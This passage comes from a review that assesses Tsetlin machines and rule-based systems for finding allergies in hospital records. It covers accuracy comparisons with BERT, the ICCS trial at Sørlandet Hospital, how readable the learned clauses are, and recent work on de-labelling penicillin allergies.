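In June 2026, Gao, Yadav and colleagues took the keywords from groups of similar news articles instead (*Clusters are All You Need*). They used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to sort unlabelled articles into 200 clusters, and learned keywords for each cluster in much the same way. The table compares both approaches with BERT used directly as a classifier. The figures are accuracies in per cent, except those for the cancer abstracts, which are F-measures.

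| Texts | Source of added words | Plain Tsetlin machine | With added words | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | GPT-4o | 90.62 | 92.10 | 93.46 |
| Single sentences about films (SST-2) | GPT-4o | 75.61 | 85.24 | 94.00 |
| Abstracts of cancer research | GPT-4o | 77.42 | 81.90 | 82.90 |
| AG News articles | GPT-4o | 88.34 | 93.10 | 94.75 |
| AG News articles | BERT clusters | 88.34 | 94.80 | 95.71 |
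| New York Times articles | BERT clusters | 88.50 | 93.72 | 94.82 |

The improved versions come within about 1.5 points of BERT on longer texts but trail it by almost nine on single sentences, where there are few words to work with. BERT is also an old model to compare against. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o to write training examples but did not test it, or any newer model, as a classifier.

The comparison has other weaknesses. In the April paper, Gao and colleagues took the scores for BERT and the plain Tsetlin machine from earlier publications instead of running all the models under the same conditions. Copying scores may have introduced errors. For fastText, an older classifier, they give 98.10% and 94.74% on two sets of Reuters news. In June, they give 94.74% and 90.99% on those sets and list the 98.10% under a different dataset, so one of the tables probably has scores shifted by a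 column. In the April paper, they also did not test the parts of their method separately, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can say about the cause of the gains.

The June results also have the same margin of error, ± 0.64, on all five datasets, which separate measurements would be unlikely to produce. The choice of 200 clusters raises the same doubt as the settings for the allergy test. With the larger version of BERT, accuracy on AG News was 92.52% with 50 clusters, 94.80% with 200 and 90.82% with 500, and the best of these is the headline result.

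Neither paper covers 20 Newsgroups or patient records. The cancer abstracts come closest to medical notes. One example from them is the sentence "There was no evidence of immunosuppression", which the plain method misses because "immunosuppression" is a rare word. When Gao and colleagues add "immune" and "suppression", a clause containing both words matches, and the program assigns the label for tumours that evade the immune system. They count this as a success, but it is worrying for allergy searches. In a patient's record, "no evidence of" a penicillin allergy should count against the label, and extra words about penicillin could make a wrong label more likely.

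The two papers are also not an independent check on the Agder group, because their co-author Yadav developed Tsetlin machines for language tasks in a doctoral thesis at the University of Agder, *Interpretable Architectures and Algorithms for Natural Language Processing* (2022). *Tsetlin machine for analysis of healthcare data*, a thesis from the Norwegian University of Life Sciences, is a more independent test, but it uses measurements from MRI scans, not text. The Tsetlin machine achieved the best overall result, an F-measure of 0.68. The thesis concludes that the method can compete with standard ones, but that the results are not quite good enough for practical use in healthcare.

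No outside group appears to have published a rerun of the allergy test, although Berge and colleagues have released their code and an anonymised version of the 431 records. Anyone could use these to tune all the methods on the training patients alone and see whether the ranking changes again. Distinguishing between methods that score within a point of each other would take several thousand more patients.

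## Whether clinicians can read and use the rules

The Tsetlin machine was no more accurate on patient records than simple linear classifiers, so the case for using it in a hospital depends largely on its clauses being readable. In 2019, Berge and colleagues printed a few example clauses from the film reviews and the hospital records. Some of the film clauses contain a single phrase. In others, one phrase changes the meaning of another, so "wonderful movie" with "but then" counts as evidence of an unfavourable review. A longer clause combines "a unique" with several phrases that must be absent.

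For the hospital records, Berge and colleagues show example clauses alongside a decision tree trained on the same data. They pick out as medically sensible the drugs Cetirizin, Zyrtec (a brand of the same drug), Ventoline and cortisone, the allergens grass and pollen, and the words "urticaria" (hives), "itchy skin" and "complicated". A nurse would recognise most of these as signs of an allergy, although "complicated" could describe almost any illness. The drugs treat allergies and asthma, so a rule that contains them may correctly identify a patient with hay fever, but an anaesthetist couldn't learn from it which drug to avoid.

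Other terms are wrong, such as "stiansand", a fragment of a city's name, presumably Kristiansand, where the hospital trust is based. Some clauses contained the name of a hospital doctor. In 2023, Berge and colleagues explained that if one doctor has treated many allergy patients, a learning algorithm may select that doctor's name over more ambiguous medical terms. The name may predict the label well in these records but would be useless at another hospital.

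Berge and colleagues reply that people can see such errors and prune them by hand before a hospital uses the rules. Readable rules make such errors easier to catch, as Rudin argues, but Berge and colleagues did not test the pruning. Their accuracy figures are for unpruned clauses, and pruning changes how the machine votes. If a clause requires "reaction" and the doctor's name, removing the name leaves a clause that fires on every record containing "reaction", while deleting the whole clause removes its vote. Accuracy would have to be measured again after either change.

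They also conclude that the clauses' explanatory power "seems to equal that of decision trees". This is their own informed judgment from looking at the examples, as the team includes a nurse and an anaesthetist. But they report no study in which other clinicians rated the clauses or used them to spot the machine's mistakes.

### One rule among hundreds of votes

A single path explains a decision tree's answer, but a Tsetlin machine's answer depends on the votes of many clauses. The invented example below has a machine with six clauses and two patients whose records both contain "rash", "reaction" and "penicillin".

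| Invented clause | Vote if it fires | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rash" AND "reaction" AND "penicillin" | +1 | Fires | Fires |
| "urticaria" AND "Zyrtec" | +1 | Fires | Does not fire |
| "pollen" AND NOT "fracture" | +1 | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| "tolerated" AND "penicillin" | −1 | Does not fire | Fires |
| "infection" AND "rash" | −1 | Fires | Fires |
| NOT "urticaria" AND NOT "pollen" | −1 | Does not fire | Fires |
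| **Vote sum and label** | | **+1, Allergy** | **−2, No Allergy** |

A nurse who saw only the first clause would have the same explanation for two opposite labels. To understand patient A's label, the nurse also needs to know that the "urticaria" clause fired. Without it, the vote would be tied and the label would be No Allergy.

This is easy to follow with six clauses. At 20 seconds per clause, reading all 500 in the hospital system would take almost three hours, and reading the 20,000 used for film reviews would take about 111 hours. Only the clauses that fire affect the vote on a given patient, but there could still be hundreds.

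Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the amount of reading. Blakely and Granmo (2020), in *Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines*, derive formulas that summarise the clauses by showing which features led to a particular prediction and which matter most to the model overall. The results corresponded with those of SHAP, a widely used method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The formulas use the clauses themselves, so they don't need a second model that imitates the first, which Rudin objects to. But SHAP also works on neural networks, so a hospital that wanted only a ranking of terms could get one without a Tsetlin machine. A ranking also leaves out which terms had to occur together, which is the main information a clause adds to a list of weights.

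In *Using Tsetlin Machine to discover interpretable rules in natural language processing applications*, Saha and colleagues keep some of those combinations. They look for recurring patterns in the clauses with frequent itemset mining, which shops use to find products that customers often buy together. If "rash" and "penicillin" appeared together in 80 clauses, a reader could see the pair once instead of 80 times. Saha and colleagues tried this on three language tasks, including judging whether a text is favourable. The patterns resembled existing rule sets and word lists, and the method's accuracy was comparable to that of some widely used alternatives.

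Abeyrathna and colleagues limit the length of clauses, which makes each clause easier to read but doesn't reduce the number of clauses. Accuracy peaked at some length and fell only gradually as the clauses shrank towards a single literal. If every clause contains one literal, the machine is a linear classifier, because each term adds or subtracts a fixed number of votes. The gradual fall therefore suggests that combinations of terms contributed fairly little on their data.

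Current software includes most of these aids. The torchtsetlin library by Thambawita and colleagues prints clauses as IF–THEN rules that name their features, ranks features for a single case or the whole model, and can limit clause length. On a small artificial problem, a machine with 20 clauses recovered and printed the rule behind the data even though 40% of the training labels were wrong. For film reviews, however, Thambawita and colleagues used 10,000 clauses per category.

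### Logistic regression is readable too

Logistic regression did about as well on the hospital records, and sorting its weights shows which terms count most for or against an allergy. Adding the weights of the terms in a patient's record, plus a constant, reproduces the decision exactly. The full list would have 38,876 entries, but each term would appear only once, and a doctor's name near the top would be at least as easy to spot as one in a clause.

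Berge and colleagues compared the readability of the clauses only with that of the decision tree, which was much less accurate. They write that the Tsetlin machine, unlike decision trees, combines interpretability with high accuracy. This is fair to say of trees, but one could say the same of logistic regression as of the Tsetlin machine. In 2023, Berge and colleagues themselves gave interpretability as one reason conventional methods remain attractive in healthcare, in a passage that covers naive Bayes and logistic regression.

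The best argument for clauses is that they can express context, such as the "but then" that reverses the meaning of "wonderful movie". They also translate directly into if-then rules for decision-support software. These advantages would matter if combining words in clauses made the classifier more accurate or helped clinicians find its errors. Clauses brought no significant gain in accuracy in the allergy classification test, and nobody measured whether they helped clinicians do this.

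### The missing "not"

The final clause in the Voltaren example requires "not" to be absent, which is plausible in a short extract but unlikely in a patient's whole record of about 37,000 words. Even if "not" made up only one word in a thousand, it would appear about 37 times. Almost every record would contain it, so the clause would almost never fire.

Berge and colleagues say that they used short extracts for clarity, and they kept common words such as "not" in the text. But they chose the vocabulary by how well each term helped predict the label. A word that occurs in nearly every record barely helps, so "not" may have been of no use in the real system.

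Adding phrases such as "not Voltaren" to the vocabulary would help. In 2019, Berge and colleagues also planned to let the machine learn from short windows of text, which would keep "not" together with the words it modifies.

### What reached the hospital

ICCS, the allergy-search system that Sørlandet Hospital tried out, already looks for negation near the relevant words. Berge and colleagues write that the system first learns word embeddings from the hospital's notes. These are lists of numbers that represent each word by the words that appear around it, so drugs with similar uses, and many misspellings, get similar lists. A clinician then enters a few seed words, such as three drug names, and the system suggests related ones, in one case 1,853 drug-related phrases. The clinician adds or removes words until the list is good enough. The concept of allergy combines 23 such vocabularies, with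 about 7,000 words and phrases in all.

Finally, ICCS applies 35 hand-written rules. A drug name counts only if a word for a reaction or symptom occurs in the same sentence or within about six words in a neighbouring one. "Anaphylaxis" counts on its own. Another rule separates "reacts to Penicillin" from "does not react to Penicillin", and another discards "the patient reacts to light" in eye examinations. The user then sees a filtered list of documents with the relevant passages highlighted.

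None of these parts is a Tsetlin machine, and the readable rules that the hospital used came from people. Neither of the team's 2023 papers on ICCS mentions the Tsetlin machine, and the hospital trial took place in 2017, the year before Granmo introduced the method. In 2019, Berge and colleagues wrote that they envisioned adding it to a decision-support system, but they do not appear to have done so.

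### The field trial

From May to August 2017, doctors and nurses in the anaesthesia and intensive care department used ICCS in their normal work. *Machine learning-driven clinical decision support system for concept-based searching* (Berge, Granmo and colleagues, 2023) reports the results, based on a survey of 52 users, interviews with 14 people, 119 hours of staff observation and the logs of all 81 users.

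Every survey respondent found the system useful, and 98% intended to continue using it. About 90% said it made them more productive. This is plausible because ICCS could search a record of about 400 documents in 10 to 15 seconds, while a manual search would generally take hours. About 40% complained that the system was not available everywhere they needed it, and 11.5% considered false alarms a disadvantage.

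The logs show lighter use than these answers might suggest. The 81 users logged in 728 times over the four months, and only 19 of them used the system more than ten times. Eleven people in the outpatient clinic, where staff screen patients before anaesthesia, made about half the logins.

Berge and colleagues conclude that ICCS increases the detection of allergies, but they mostly measured what users thought of it. They had no comparison group and did not count how many allergies staff found with and without the system. The interviews give some support for the conclusion. Two respondents at first used ICCS only for patients with known allergies, but began using it for everyone after it found severe allergies they had not known about.

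Staff came to trust the system by checking its output. The highlighted passages made this easy, and users did not need to read the 35 rules. Berge and colleagues worried that some users were already relying on ICCS too much. They advise against using it instead of reading the notes while nobody can guarantee that it finds every allergy. After the trial, the department adopted ICCS for regular use.

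The team's reported recall of 92.6% and precision of 88.8% for ICCS come from their 2017 study, not from this trial. In that study, they compared the system's results on real clinical notes with a hand-compiled list of patients' allergies. At those rates, ICCS misses about 7 allergies in 100, and about one in nine of its findings is wrong.

### The 2023 comparison

Later in 2023, Berge and colleagues compared ICCS with a range of learning methods on the allergy task from the Tsetlin machine paper. They used 430 patients instead of 431, but the numbers of documents and words match those from 2019, so this is almost certainly the same dataset. The table gives some of the results as percentages. A convolutional neural network looks for patterns in short stretches of text.

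| Method | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCS, with a person assigning the label | 92.6 | 97.9 | 95.1 |
| Convolutional network with word embeddings | 74.2 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| Convolutional network alone | 69.3 | 67.9 | 68.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 66.4 | 70.5 | 68.4 |
| Logistic regression | 69.0 | 59.6 | 64.0 |
| Decision tree | 64.7 | 61.2 | 62.9 |

The paper leaves the Tsetlin machine out of the comparison, although Granmo is a co-author, and gives no reason. The machine's earlier score of about 69%, close to that of the plain convolutional network, can't simply be added because scores from the two studies aren't comparable enough. Logistic regression, for instance, scored 69.6% in the 2018 preprint and 64.0% in this paper on what seem to be the same patients.

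The team used ICCS to retrieve each patient's allergy information, then classified all 430 cases by hand from its output, whereas the other methods had to produce the labels themselves. The 21-point lead is therefore the combined result of ICCS and a human reader. This is close to how a hospital would use the system, but we can infer little from it about how ICCS would perform alone.

Even so, the result weakens the case for learning the rules from labelled records. Two health professionals took about three months to annotate these patients' records, and no learning method got above 75% with them. Berge and colleagues conclude that success in practice still depends largely on experts using their knowledge to build precise vocabularies and rules.

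### A machine small enough to read

*Prediction of the infecting organism in peritoneal dialysis patients with acute peritonitis* (Tarasyuk, Gorbenko and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing a complete decision that a person can follow. It used data from 82 adults treated in Cardiff. Peritoneal dialysis cleans the blood through the lining of the abdomen, and the lining can become infected. Laboratory cultures may take days to identify the bacteria, so the researchers tried to predict the type from 49 measurements of the immune response, without using any text.

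Tarasyuk and colleagues concede that the raw clauses can be hard for people to understand, especially when there are many. They gave the Tsetlin machine only 20 clauses per category and drew each one as a grid, in which each row is a measurement and colours show the ranges where its value must or must not fall. In one example, a patient's results matched three of the ten clauses in favour of one group of bacteria and none of the ten for the other, so the vote was three to nil.

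When the machine had to choose among five categories at once, it correctly classified 59.6% of patients held out from training, compared with 36.6% for a neural network of similar size. Tarasyuk and colleagues then split the problem into four yes-or-no steps, each with an accuracy between 92 and 100%. A patient who needs all four steps can be misclassified at any of them, and multiplying the four accuracies gives about 80%. The groups were also small, and the last step, which had 100% accuracy, involved 31 patients, or about six in each test. The researchers tuned the specificity separately for each step and had no independent group of patients for a final check. They recommend such a check as future work.

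Tarasyuk and colleagues measured accuracy after pruning, which Berge and colleagues did not. For one step, they cut the model to eight measurements and 16 clauses in total and report an accuracy of 95.24%. That equals 60 correct out of 63, and 63 is the total number of patients at that step, so the figure appears to include patients the machine had trained on. The team included immunologists, who found that the chosen measurements largely agreed with earlier research. But Tarasyuk and colleagues, too, report no test of whether doctors outside the team could understand the grids or make better decisions with them.

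### Finding allergies in records in 2026

Recent work on allergy records often aims to remove wrong entries as well as find allergies. In *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026), Elkhalifa, Devey and colleagues report that about 10% of hospital patients have a penicillin allergy on record, but that fewer than one in ten of those entries reflects a real, clinically significant allergy. A wrong entry harms patients because doctors then prescribe other antibiotics, which are often more toxic and lead to more infections and longer stays. A false alarm from an allergy search could therefore harm a patient, as well as waste a doctor's time, if it ends up in the record.

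The most widely used digital tools for this task are still hand-written rules. PEN-FAST, for example, uses a few facts about a past reaction to identify low-risk patients, whom staff can then test with a supervised dose. Elkhalifa and colleagues value such rules because they are transparent and easy to audit, and suggest them as the benchmark for newer methods. Researchers have also trained classifiers to sort reactions by type and risk from free text. Negation and local vocabulary remain difficult for programs that read notes, and researchers have tested most models only at the hospital that supplied the training data. Those tried elsewhere performed markedly worse.

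Large language models are the newest option. In evaluations cited by Elkhalifa and colleagues, they identified clinical findings in notes with at least 90% accuracy without being given examples of the task, even when the notes only implied the findings. They can also invent plausible details, especially when a record contains little information. Elkhalifa and colleagues therefore want any summary that could change an allergy entry to link to the original record, and they want a clinician to approve the change. Staff at Sørlandet Hospital checked ICCS in much the same way in 2017, by reading the highlighted passages in the notes.
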